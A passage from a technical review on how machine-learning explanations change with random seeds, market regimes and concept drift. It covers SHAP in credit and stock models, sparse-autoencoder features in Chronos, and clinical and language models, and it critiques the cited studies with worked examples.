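| Credit default | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| LSTM, 2005–2006 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| GRU, 2005–2006 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| LSTM, 2007–2008 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| GRU, 2007–2008 | 7.4 | 1.1 |

The last three figures for predictions are too small to distinguish from zero. So the share-price networks fit the paper's summary, that arbitrary settings change explanations but leave predictions similar. The credit networks fit it less well, because a new seed lowered the figure for their predictions by more points than the figure for their explanations.

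The scale is also a problem because the team rescaled explanations and predictions separately, so a point doesn't represent the same difference in similarity on both scales. Even if all the explanations were nearly identical, the least similar pair would still score 0. The same problem affects the paper's comparison of average similarity, which was 73.9 for the credit networks' predictions and 52.8 for their explanations.

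The rankings of inputs are better evidence, because they don't depend on the scale. Among credit networks with an accuracy above 78 per cent, the customer's latest repayment status was the most important input in 34 per cent and the least important in another 34 per cent. The customer's sex was the most important input in 9 per cent. Repayment status is oddly common at both ends, perhaps because the ranking used signed values, so that "least important" meant "most negative". In that case the networks disagreed about the direction of the effect, and the paper does report that some explanations switched from positive to negative.

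An accuracy of 78 per cent is also only slightly above the 77.9 per cent that a model would reach by predicting "no default" for everyone. The networks had still learned something, because their average squared error was 0.13, while a constant forecast of the default rate would have an error of about 0.17.

The simpler models hardly varied. Kumar and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the credit data with five different procedures and got consistent coefficients. This is nearly guaranteed, because a logistic regression normally has a single best set of coefficients for given data and a given penalty, and each procedure searches for that set. The stability removes one source of doubt about the explanation, but the coefficients can still change over time. Coqueret and Laguerre's monthly regressions didn't use random seeds either, and their coefficients kept changing with the market.

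Some of the instability in the networks' explanations may come from SHAP rather than the networks. The team used a fast approximation, DeepLift SHAP, and acknowledged that its errors could add to the differences. The practical risk for a bank is much the same either way. A developer who knows that equally accurate networks produce different explanations can pick the network whose explanation the risk committee will like. Kumar and colleagues call this a moral hazard and recommend that developers train many versions of a model before deployment and measure how much the explanations vary.

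### Comparing periods with seeds

A change in explanation between two market periods means little unless it is compared with the variation between seeds. Suppose a firm retrains its model in 2020 and volatility's share of total SHAP importance rises from 20 to 30 per cent. If models trained on the 2019 data with five different seeds give shares of 14, 18, 20, 25 and 31 per cent, a change of seed alone could explain the rise. If those models all give between 19 and 21 per cent, and five models trained on the 2020 data with different seeds all give between 29 and 31, the new data are the likely cause.

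With many inputs, the firm can compare distances between whole lists of SHAP values:

excess change = D(2019, 2020) − ½ [ D(2019, 2019) + D(2020, 2020) ]

D(2019, 2020) is the average distance between a 2019 network and a 2020 network. The terms in brackets are the average distances between seeds within each year. An excess near zero means the two years differ no more than two seeds within a year do. The firm should also retrain on random subsets of the days within one year, because a different sample of the same market can change an explanation.

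Kumar and colleagues measured distances between networks only within each period, 2005–2006 and 2007–2008, so their results don't show how much any one network's explanation changed when the crisis came.

If the firm keeps the old weights and only feeds in new data, a new seed cannot have caused a change in the SHAP values. But the SHAP values of a network trained from another seed might have changed differently. Running several frozen networks with different seeds on the new data shows whether the change is general or specific to one network.

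### Calm and volatile markets

Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *RegimeFolio*, compared explanations across three volatility regimes. They classified each trading day from 2020 to 2024 by whether the VIX was in the lowest, middle or highest third of its range over the previous 252 trading days. They then trained separate models, built from decision trees, for each regime and each sector of a group of 34 large US companies. The SHAP importance of each kind of input, as a percentage of the total, was:

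| Inputs | Calm markets | Middle third | Volatile markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 8.9% | 23.4% | 45.6% |
| Momentum | 34.2% | 19.8% | 8.7% |
| Company fundamentals | 23.4% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| Reversion to the mean | 15.6% | 26.7% | 14.5% |
| Sector | 17.9% | 11.2% | 13.4% |

Momentum's share fell by three quarters between calm and volatile markets, while the share of volatility measures rose fivefold. Zhang and colleagues think this confirms that the models found real economic relationships. They reason that price trends persist in calm markets and risk dominates in a crisis.

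Differences this large might well exceed the differences between seeds, but the study can't show this because every model used the same seed, 42. The regimes also differed in their days, models and input standardisation all at once. The numbers need some caution because fundamental ratios account for about a fifth of the importance in the table, but the paper's list of inputs contains none. The paper also gives the strategy's return in volatile markets as 39.0 per cent in one place and 8.9 per cent in another. *KASPER* (Oad, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) also reports SHAP values that differ by regime, but its R² of 0.89 for next-day returns is so high that leakage is a more likely explanation than skill.

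A cleaner design keeps the model fixed. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tree-based model on US stocks from 1995 to 2009 and computed the SHAP shares of its 30 inputs for each month of a test period from 2012 to 2023. They then searched for earlier months in which the SHAP shares had changed in a similar way, to give readers context for the model's forecasts.

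Since the weights never changed, any movement in the shares must have come from the inputs. Under the linear formula, an input gets large SHAP values when it is far from its average, so volatility becomes more "important" in a turbulent month even if its relation to returns hasn't changed. A change in a frozen model's SHAP values is therefore evidence of input shift, but it doesn't show whether concept drift occurred.

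### Can stable SHAP values rule out concept drift?

Rao and Rojas (2025), in *Predicting Market Troughs*, reach the opposite conclusion, that there was no concept drift. They trained a linear classifier on data from April 2013 to June 2023 to recognise the last days before the S&P 500 reaches a major low. Its AUC was 0.89 on the following two years. They compared bar charts of the average size of each input's SHAP values in the first and second halves of those two years, and found them very similar. They call this "strong evidence" that the relationships the model had learned still held.

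A small example shows why the inference fails. A frozen model has learned y = 0.5x, which was correct. Then the truth becomes y = −0.5x, while x keeps taking the same four values:

| x | Forecast | SHAP value | Old outcome | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The average of x is zero, so each SHAP value is 0.5x. When the relation reverses completely, every SHAP value stays the same, and their average size remains 0.75. The average squared error rises from 0 to 2.5, four times the error of a constant forecast of zero (0.625). Ordinary SHAP uses only the model and its inputs, so a change that affects only the outcomes doesn't alter the SHAP values.

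Retraining would not necessarily change the bar chart. A model refitted to the new data would learn y = −0.5x and all its SHAP values would change sign, but their average size would still be 0.75.

The matching charts therefore mainly show that the inputs behaved alike in the two halves. Rao and Rojas had already checked something similar by comparing the distributions of the main inputs in the training and test periods. They also tested the predictions against outcomes by tracking the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), over a moving 63-day window. The score stayed near zero except around the two market lows in the test period, when it rose. But forecasting zero every day would have produced the same pattern. Each half of the test period also contains only one low (October 2023 and April 2025), which is too few to establish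 that a relationship is stable.

To detect concept drift, an analyst can attribute the model's loss instead of its forecast. In the example, replacing x by its average makes every forecast zero and gives a squared error of 0.625 in both periods. Before the change, restoring x lowers the error to 0, so its contribution to the loss is −0.625. Afterwards, restoring x raises the error to 2.5, so its contribution is +1.875, and the switch from negative to positive shows that x now makes the forecasts worse. Kim and colleagues credit Lundberg and colleagues with proposing this method and using it to trace a model's decline in performance over time to particular inputs.

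The drawback is that the analyst has to wait for outcomes, which are very noisy in finance. A monthly forecast with an R² of 0.05 has a correlation of about 0.22 with returns. A correlation estimated from n months of data has a standard error of roughly 1/√n. If the correlation fell to zero, the change would take about 80 months to reach two standard errors. If the correlation completely reversed, the change would reach that threshold in about 20 months. Attributing the loss to individual inputs can't avoid this noise, and dividing a weak signal among 30 inputs makes the wait longer.

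### What drift costs a forecaster

The reversal in the example costs less in squared error if the model has far more predictors than observations, though not for a reassuring reason. Coqueret and Laguerre derive the expected error for this overparametrized case too. With uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, the part that depends on the coefficients β is:

(1/c) ‖β_new − β_old‖² + (1 − 1/c) ‖β_new‖²

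As before, c is the number of predictors divided by the number of observations. If a single coefficient goes from 0.5 to −0.5, this part of the error is 0.625 when c = 2 and 0.265 when c = 50, the ratio in the trading strategy they tested. For a forecast of zero every month, it would be 0.25. The reversal raises the larger model's error less because its forecasts were already close to zero.

Trading profits are more sensitive to changes in the coefficients. The strategy invests in proportion to its forecast, and with independent predictors its expected return is proportional to the sum of the products of the old and new coefficients. This sum is positive if the coefficients stay the same and zero if the new ones are unrelated to the old ones. If the coefficients reverse sign, the strategy loses as much as it would have earned had they stayed the same. These changes harm the return relative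 to its risk most when the signal is weak, as it is in share prices.

Coqueret and Laguerre also simulated a market in which the fitted relation between predictors and returns carried over from the training data to the following month. The strategy earned substantially more there than in the real market. But the simulated returns also contained no noise or hidden variables, so drift accounts for only part of the gap.

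In a more realistic test, an investor chose the strategy's main setting according to what had worked best over the previous 15 years. From 1930 to 2019 this earned an average of 6.5 per cent a month before costs, at very high risk, compared with 13.1 per cent for the best setting in hindsight. In 1960–1974 the investor lost 6.8 per cent a month, while the best setting gained 6.7 per cent. Choosing in hindsight also favours settings that were lucky, so drift may not explain the whole difference.

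Market predictors can also drift after they are published. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 variables that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns. Portfolios built on these variables earned 26 per cent less after the original study's data ended and 58 per cent less after publication. The first decline suggests that some of the patterns were partly luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline to investors who read the research and trade on it, the process that makes markets "anti-inductive". If a frozen model relied on one of these predictors, the predictor's SHAP values for the same inputs would stay the same even as the profit disappeared.

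### Language models that read financial news

Some forecasters now use a language model to turn news into numbers and a second, simpler model to turn the numbers into a forecast. This separates two steps that drift can affect. Tatsat and Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, were early in applying SAEs to financial language models in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). They tried SAEs on tasks such as sentiment analysis, trading and bias detection, and suggested that banks could use them to meet regulators' demands for transparency.

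In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, using an existing SAE with 131,072 features. They assigned 7,278 of the features to 46 economic topics, such as leverage and monetary policy. To check the labels, they strengthened the features for one topic at a time and asked the model to name three financial concepts. Strengthening the "derivatives" features produced words such as "option" and "straddle".

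They then used the strengths of these features in company news to forecast share returns. A portfolio that bought the shares with the highest forecast returns and bet against those with the lowest had an annual Sharpe ratio (average return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility) of 5.22. The ratio was 3.67 using the language model's ordinary activations and 3.84 using only the 50 most predictive features. So using labelled features did not reduce forecasting power.

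In its simplest form, such a forecast is a weighted sum:

forecast = Σ a_j f_j(article)

f_j is the strength of feature j in the article, and a_j is the weight that the second model gives it. While the language model and the SAE stay the same, so do the feature strengths for a given article. But investors may welcome an interest-rate cut in one year as cheap credit and fear it in another as a sign of recession, so the right value of a_j can change sign. A single Sharpe ratio averages over such changes and can't reveal them.

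A model can represent a relevant concept and still give it too little weight, as an example from 2008 shows. Chen and colleagues used the language model to forecast the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from news articles. During the financial crisis, it predicted a rise, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. Its explanation cited investors' flight to safety but left out the central bank's rate cuts. When the researchers strengthened the feature most closely associated with quantitative easing (a central bank's large-scale purchases of bonds), the model predicted a fall and cited the central bank's response. However, they chose that feature knowing how 2008 had turned out, while an analyst in a new crisis would have to choose a feature before knowing the outcome.

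The language model's training text may also describe what happened after an old news article was published. Its forecasts can then look better for the years that text covers, and a later decline can look like concept drift even if the market's response to news hasn't changed. To look for real drift, an analyst can test only on articles published after the training text ends, keep the language model and SAE fixed, and estimate the weights a_j separately for each period. The SAE must stay fixed because training with another seed can yield partly different features.

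## Chronos, a forecasting model trained on many kinds of time series

Twenty years of share prices include only a handful of crashes. Adding electricity demand, road traffic and retail sales to the training data gives a model far more examples of sudden jumps and falls, and it may have learned what usually follows them. If so, a shift in a new series might be a familiar kind of input.

Suppose a shop sells about 100 items a day, then expands and sells about 200. This is concept drift for a model that learned the shop's usual sales for each weekday, and its forecasts are now too low. A second model reads the recent sales history and has learned from many other series that sales tend to stay at a new level after a jump, so it forecasts about 200. Its rule is equally correct before and after the expansion, so the expansion is only an input shift for this model.

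Amazon's Chronos is a model of the second kind. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (*Chronos*, 2024) trained the original version on 28 public datasets with about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations. They added a million artificial series built from random combinations of trends, smooth variation and repeating cycles.

### How Chronos turns numbers into tokens

Chronos uses the design of a language model, so it needs tokens. It first divides every value by the average absolute value of the history, s:

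x̃ = x / s, where s = (|x₁| + … + |x_C|) / C

Here C is the number of values in the history. For daily sales of 80, 100, 120 and 100, s is 100 and the scaled values are 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1. Chronos then replaces each scaled value with the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced values between −15 and 15, each with its own token. In the example, neighbouring tokens represent sales 0.73 items apart. To forecast, the network gives every token a probability of coming next, draws one at random, adds it to the history and repeats. Many such runs give a range of possible futures.

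Scaling removes the absolute level of a series. A series that jumps from 100 to 200 halfway through the history produces the same tokens as one that jumps from 10 to 20, which should help the network apply what it learned in one field to another. But if the jump happened before the history starts, the series produces the same tokens as one that never jumped.

The limit of 15 matters for share returns. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) explains that Chronos can represent values only up to about 15s in either direction. If the average absolute daily return is 0.7 per cent, the limit is 10.5 per cent, so falls of 12 per cent and 20 per cent get the same token. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) also warns that extreme returns are grouped into a few tokens at the edge of the range. Tokenization therefore removes some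 information about the size of a crash before the data reaches the first layer. Prices are less affected because they rarely reach 15 times their recent average.

### Features for sudden changes

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, March 2026) is the first SAE study of a general forecasting model. It covers the largest original Chronos model, which has 710 million weights. A 24-layer encoder reads the history and a 24-layer decoder produces the forecast. Mishra trained SAEs, each with 8,192 features, at six points: an early, a middle and the last encoder layer; a middle and the last decoder layer; and the place where the middle decoder layer takes in information from the encoder.

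To label the features, Mishra generated artificial series with known properties, such as trends, cycles and level shifts (sudden moves to a new level). Each feature received the label of the property that its strength correlated with best, or no label if every correlation was weak. The encoder layers differed a good deal:

| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Upward level shift | Downward level shift | Seasonality |
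|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 66 | 46 | 12 |
| Middle | 25.8% | 1,024 | fewer than 10 | 45 |
| Last | 59.8% | 1,097 | 210 | 1,439 |

Mishra describes the middle layer as a hub for detecting change. Level shifts account for nearly half of its labelled features, although the last layer has more level-shift features in total. The lack of features for downward shifts is odd, and discouraging for anyone who wants to detect crashes. One possible reason is that values are high after an upward shift, so a feature that responds to any high value could have been labelled as detecting upward shifts.

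Mishra then removed features and measured the damage with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole range of forecasts with the outcome y:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over draws. If the forecast is 8 or 12 with equal probability and the outcome is 10, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so the CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1. A forecast of exactly 12 would score 2. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the units of the data.

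For each ablation, Mishra set one feature's strength to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features and let the network continue from there. The data were readings from electricity transformers (the ETT datasets), and most tests used 256 stretches of data with four sampled futures each. All 392 ablations, which covered only the encoder, made the forecasts worse:

| Encoder layer | Ablations | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise |
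|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Middle | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| Last | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| Last, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

Cumulatively removing 64 features raised the CRPS from 2.61 to 25.32 in the middle layer but lowered it from 3.62 to 2.73 in the last layer. Mishra suggests that some last-layer features help across the many fields Chronos was trained on but hurt on electricity transformer data, so removing them adapts the model to this one field. If so, removing the same features should worsen forecasts in other fields, but Mishra ran the ablations only on ETT. The improvement was much smaller in the larger test, where removing 200 features lowered the CRPS only from 3.59 to 3.58.

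### What the ablations measured

Removing any one of the 200 features raises the forecast error, but removing them all together does not. The likely cause is the SAE itself. Its reconstruction of an activation is never perfect, so putting the reconstruction into the network changes the forecast even if every feature is still there. Mishra reports each single ablation as a rise over the original error. That rise probably includes the error added by the reconstruction, which Mishra doesn't report separately.

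The larger test on the last layer fits this explanation well. Its 200 increases in error averaged 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. It is very unlikely that 200 features are equally important, but the increases would be this similar if SAE reconstruction alone added about 2.37 to the error each time. The unmodified model's error would then be about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22, and the "improved" score of 2.73 would be worse than leaving Chronos unmodified. The cumulative tests also start from different errors (7.05, 2.61 and 3.62) with the same model and data, which would happen if each included the error added by a different SAE.

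So the finding that every ablation did harm is weak evidence that every feature matters. The middle layer's largest increase is 30 times the median for that layer, so some directions there clearly have a large effect on the forecast. But the study did not compare them with random directions of the same size, and simple controls of this sort overturned the claim about regime features in the Mamba study.

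The study shows that the middle layer contains many features labelled as upward level shifts and that removing some of the layer's features does great damage, but it doesn't show that these are the same features. Mishra doesn't give the label of the most damaging feature, and three quarters of the layer's features have no label (82.8 per cent across all six points). If the 64 ablated features were typical of the layer, only about eight of them were labelled as upward level shifts.

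The last layer may also matter little regardless of the data. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) reports blocks of neighbouring layers with very similar activations in Chronos and related models. Skipping layers inside these blocks made the models up to 52 per cent faster with little loss of accuracy.

### Representing a change and responding to it

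Even a correctly labelled feature may have little influence on the forecast. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine general forecasting models, including Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos. They generated pairs of histories with identical random noise and one difference, such as a steeper trend. They checked whether a linear probe could read the differing property from the activations, and whether the forecast changed as it should. A response of 1 means the forecast changed by the right amount, 0.5 means it changed by half that amount, and a negative number means it changed in the wrong direction.

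In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, the probes came within 5 per cent of what an ideal observer could infer from the history. The median response was only 0.46, and three models lowered the slope of their forecasts when the trend became steeper. Chronos-2 was among the better models, with responses between 0.62 and 1.10.

The response also depended on the surrounding data. Yang and colleagues added artificial trends to real series, and probes could still read these trends well. At the strongest setting, the typical response was 0.89 on a dataset of electricity use and −0.62 on one of the ETT datasets. A feature found in one field therefore may not work the same way in another.

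The probes could usually tell series with level shifts from the twelve other types, but the team left level shifts out of the response test because it lacked a suitable reference forecast.

### Real market breaks

One experiment did use market crashes. Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *time2time*, ran Chronos and another forecaster, Toto, on 128-day stretches of the Nasdaq-100 share index from the crashes of 2000, 2008 and 2020. At one layer they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation number over time. Then they ran the models on a calm period and replaced its statistics with those of a crash:

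h′ = σ_crash · (h − μ_calm) / σ_calm + μ_crash

The forecasts turned sharply downwards. The reverse swap, which put statistics from a calm period into a crash period, suppressed the predicted falls. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a concept of a market crash. They conclude that the models have also learned how severe a crash is, because the 2000 statistics produced the deepest falls and the 2020 statistics produced the mildest.

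Three crashes and three calm periods are too few to rule out simpler explanations. A cooling furnace also produces a falling series, and its statistics might lower the forecast just as well. The 2020 stretch runs until 6 June, when the index had already regained its earlier high, so its mild effect may reflect the recovery. The swap also changes every activation at once, so it can't show whether Mishra's level-shift features are responsible.

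A proper test of those features would need independently dated breaks, such as the Swiss National Bank's sudden removal of its cap on the franc on 15 January 2015. Researchers would choose the features using only artificial series. The features should then become active just after real breaks and stay inactive in equally volatile periods without one. Removing them should damage forecasts more after a break than in calm periods, and more than removing equally active features or random directions does. The baseline has to be the full SAE reconstruction, and an untrained Chronos should fail the test.

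Passing the test would show that the network can recognise a jump that has already happened, but it would be weak evidence that the network can recognise other kinds of change. The original Chronos reads one series at a time, so if share prices no longer rise when interest rates fall, nothing in its input shows that the relation has changed.

### Stricter tests of forecasting features

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, published in October, supplied two of the missing controls. Their protocol, TSEval, has six parts, which check:

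- how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations
- whether each feature is active in similar contexts
- whether its strength follows something measurable, such as slope or volatility
- how much the forecast changes without it
- whether subtracting it directly from the original activation has the same effect
- whether it adds anything to a list of important inputs

For the fourth part, they compare the error without a feature to the error with the full SAE reconstruction, so the error that the SAE itself adds cancels out. If the error is 1.20 for the original model, 3.57 with the full reconstruction, and 3.59 with a feature removed, then removing the feature increases the error by 0.02. Measured against the original model, the increase would appear to be 2.39.

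A new SAE, also called TSAE, was tested on PatchTST, a forecaster trained separately on each dataset. Some of the SAE's features are shared by all variables and others belong to one variable, and training discourages features from switching on and off between similar neighbouring segments. On three ETT datasets, it reconstructed activations more accurately than four other SAEs. But more accurate reconstruction didn't guarantee more meaningful features. On one of the datasets, its features had a correlation of 0.57 with measurable properties of the signal, compared with 0.75 for the SAE with the least accurate reconstruction.

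Liu and Xie also paired selected features with others that were active about as often but followed the signal less closely. Removing a selected shared feature moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing its partner. For features that belonged to one variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but 1.30 and 1.06 on the others. So some features affect the forecast more than similarly active ones, though the test covered a few hand-picked features with 12 examples each. Because each SAE was trained and tested on the same dataset, the results don't show whether a feature keeps its meaning in a new field.

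### Explanations for changing patients and practice

Hospitals need explanations to keep their meaning while treatments and patients change. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a small decision tree on early data and then freezing it. Each path through the tree is a concept defined by fixed thresholds, such as "over 70 with low blood pressure". A neural network learns to assign patients to these concepts, and a final layer turns the concepts into a prediction. The network and the final layer continue to learn from new patients.

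The model was tested on intensive-care admissions from 2001 to 2012, divided into three-year periods. It predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.82 on the current period and 0.78 on earlier ones, compared with 0.81 and 0.76 for the best rival, so the fixed concepts did not reduce accuracy. Across all the datasets, the network agreed with the tree's rules on 81 to 91 per cent of patients. For the rest, the explanation gave the wrong rule. When the team redrew the tree for each new group of patients, agreement in a test on public data fell from 0.89 to 0.69.

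This design copes well with concept drift. If a new treatment saves more patients over 70 with low blood pressure, the final layer can lower their predicted risk without changing the concept. A change in measurement is more dangerous because the concept can keep its name but select different patients, as when a hospital adopts a blood test that gives higher readings and the old threshold stays in place. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a fixed set of inputs, and they haven't yet tested the explanations with clinicians.

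The other approach is to learn concepts from a trained model and check them on later patients. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) described an SAE whose features each cover a few clinical variables over limited stretches of time. They trained it on the intensive-care database MIMIC-III and applied it unchanged to patients from its successor, MIMIC-IV, who were admitted from 2014 onwards.

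To test the explanations, they altered the inputs that each one marked as important and measured how much the prediction changed. This score fell only from 0.149 to 0.130, while the score for integrated gradients, a standard method, fell from 0.086 to 0.045. The explanations also matched an established score of organ failure equally well in both groups (AUC 0.756). But the shift was mild, since both databases come from the same Boston hospital and the predictive model was as accurate on the later patients as on the earlier ones.

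A language model wrote the concept labels after reading summaries of example patients, and four clinicians gave a sample of the labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, written explanations based on the concepts no longer clearly beat those based on a plain list of important inputs. A hospital that keeps such a dictionary for years would therefore have to recheck the labels against new patients, even if the features still work.

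## Sparse-autoencoder features in language models

A hospital that keeps a dictionary of concepts for years is relying on one particular SAE. If it retrained the SAE with a new random seed, it might get a different dictionary, even with the same model and patients. Researchers have measured the size of this effect in language models, and have also studied what happens to SAE features as a text gets longer and as the language model is trained further.

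### A new seed for the SAE

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. The features of an SAE have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 4,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore used an algorithm that pairs each feature with a partner in the other SAE and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

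cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The matching algorithm ran once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of their features. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42 per cent. Even among nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while a larger dictionary or more active features per token reduced it.

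Many of the unshared features look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this label predicted with 87 per cent accuracy whether a passage activated the feature. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. So an auditor who doesn't find a dangerous concept in one SAE can't conclude that the language model lacks it.

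Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. For each feature i in one SAE they estimated the probability that it reappears:

p_i = (number of other SAEs with a feature whose cosine with i is at least 0.7) / 95

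Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if p_i was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The average p_i was about 0.75. This is much higher than the overlap Paulo and Belrose found, probably in part because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries.

Stability also depends on how the SAE limits the number of active features. A ReLU SAE penalises the total strength of the features, a TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a minimum strength for each feature:

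| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The TopK design reconstructs activations best but has the most unstable features. Longer training doesn't remove them all, since about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

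The unstable features contribute less to the language model's predictions. They are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues corrected for this by removing four unstable features for every stable one, and removing the unstable features still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases such as "no longer".

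### Different features, same subspace

A feature found by one SAE can be missing from another even when the second SAE captures the same information. Suppose three features in one SAE have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another have (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none of them match at a cutoff of 0.7.

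Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations built from 100 known features. Eighty had unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, one SAE's unstable features spanned nearly the same main directions as another's.

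The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the artificial data because the shared subspace is large. The unstable features span an effective 59 to 65 per cent of the dimensions of GPT-2's activations. Two random subspaces that each fill 60 per cent of a space overlap a good deal by chance, because a vector from one has on average 60 per cent of its squared length in the other. The team also acknowledges that the plane experiment shows one way instability can arise but doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

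Training 96 SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted stability from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUC of 0.869 on the small model Pythia-70M. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features with closer neighbours were more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more room for SAEs to learn different directions.

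Crowding might make it easier for an unrelated direction to pass the 0.7 cutoff, so Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The stable features responded to the same text as their matches, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activation strengths across tokens. Second-best matches were almost uncorrelated.

Their predictor did worse than guessing (AUC 0.414) when they applied it to another model, GPT-2, without adjusting for the different scale of that model's statistics. Rescaling the statistics, which requires no new labels, raised the AUC to 0.772.

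### Good labels for an untrained model

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, yet many features still had high interpretability scores. The score is the share of correct predictions a language model makes when it reads a feature's label and predicts which new passages activate the feature.

A random network's activations still depend on the input, as in the untrained Mamba, so a feature that responds to the word "lock" can get an accurate label. The scoring may also be too generous. As the paper describes it, the test used 14 passages per feature, 12 of them chosen because the feature was active in them, so predicting "active" every time would score about 0.86. Paulo and Belrose's test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so the same strategy would have scored 0.5.

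Other common tests have a similar weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. The best frozen versions explained 12 to 13 per cent less variance but were at most 4.5 per cent worse on tests of probing and of editing the model's output. Stability across seeds is harder to achieve by accident, though a stable feature may still have little effect on the model's behaviour.

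### Features at different positions in a text

Even with one SAE and one language model, the data change as a text goes on. By the 500th token of a story, the activation may carry information about characters, places and events that the first sentence hadn't mentioned. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the usual way of training SAEs ignores this. For a text of T tokens, training minimises

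Σ_t ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖² + λ Σ_t R(f_t)

where h_t is the activation at token t, ĥ_t is its reconstruction, f_t is the list of feature strengths, R is the penalty for active features and λ is the weight of the penalty. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising exp(−cost), and the exponential of a sum is a product. The penalty therefore becomes

exp(−λ Σ_t R(f_t)) = Π_t exp(−λ R(f_t))

This product acts as a Bayesian prior, which gives the probability of each pattern of features before anyone has seen the activations. It has one factor per token, so features at different tokens are independent under it. For example, if a feature for central banks is active at token 100, that doesn't make it more likely to be active at token 101, although in a real news article it would. The prior is also stationary, meaning that its factors have the same form at every token, so the expected number of active features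 is the same at the start and end of a text.

Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe activations in two language models rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data they had made stationary for comparison. They also found that a weighted sum of the activations at the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance. This is far more than would be expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's activations, would capture about 22 per cent of a random vector.

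The mismatch matters most if the SAE's limit on active features per token is too low. Lubana and colleagues prove that if this limit is no higher than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally, and reconstruction is still accurate, then some neighbouring activations must have different feature strengths. They argue that the SAE will split one continuous concept into pieces. A topic that develops smoothly over a page could then appear as a series of unrelated features.

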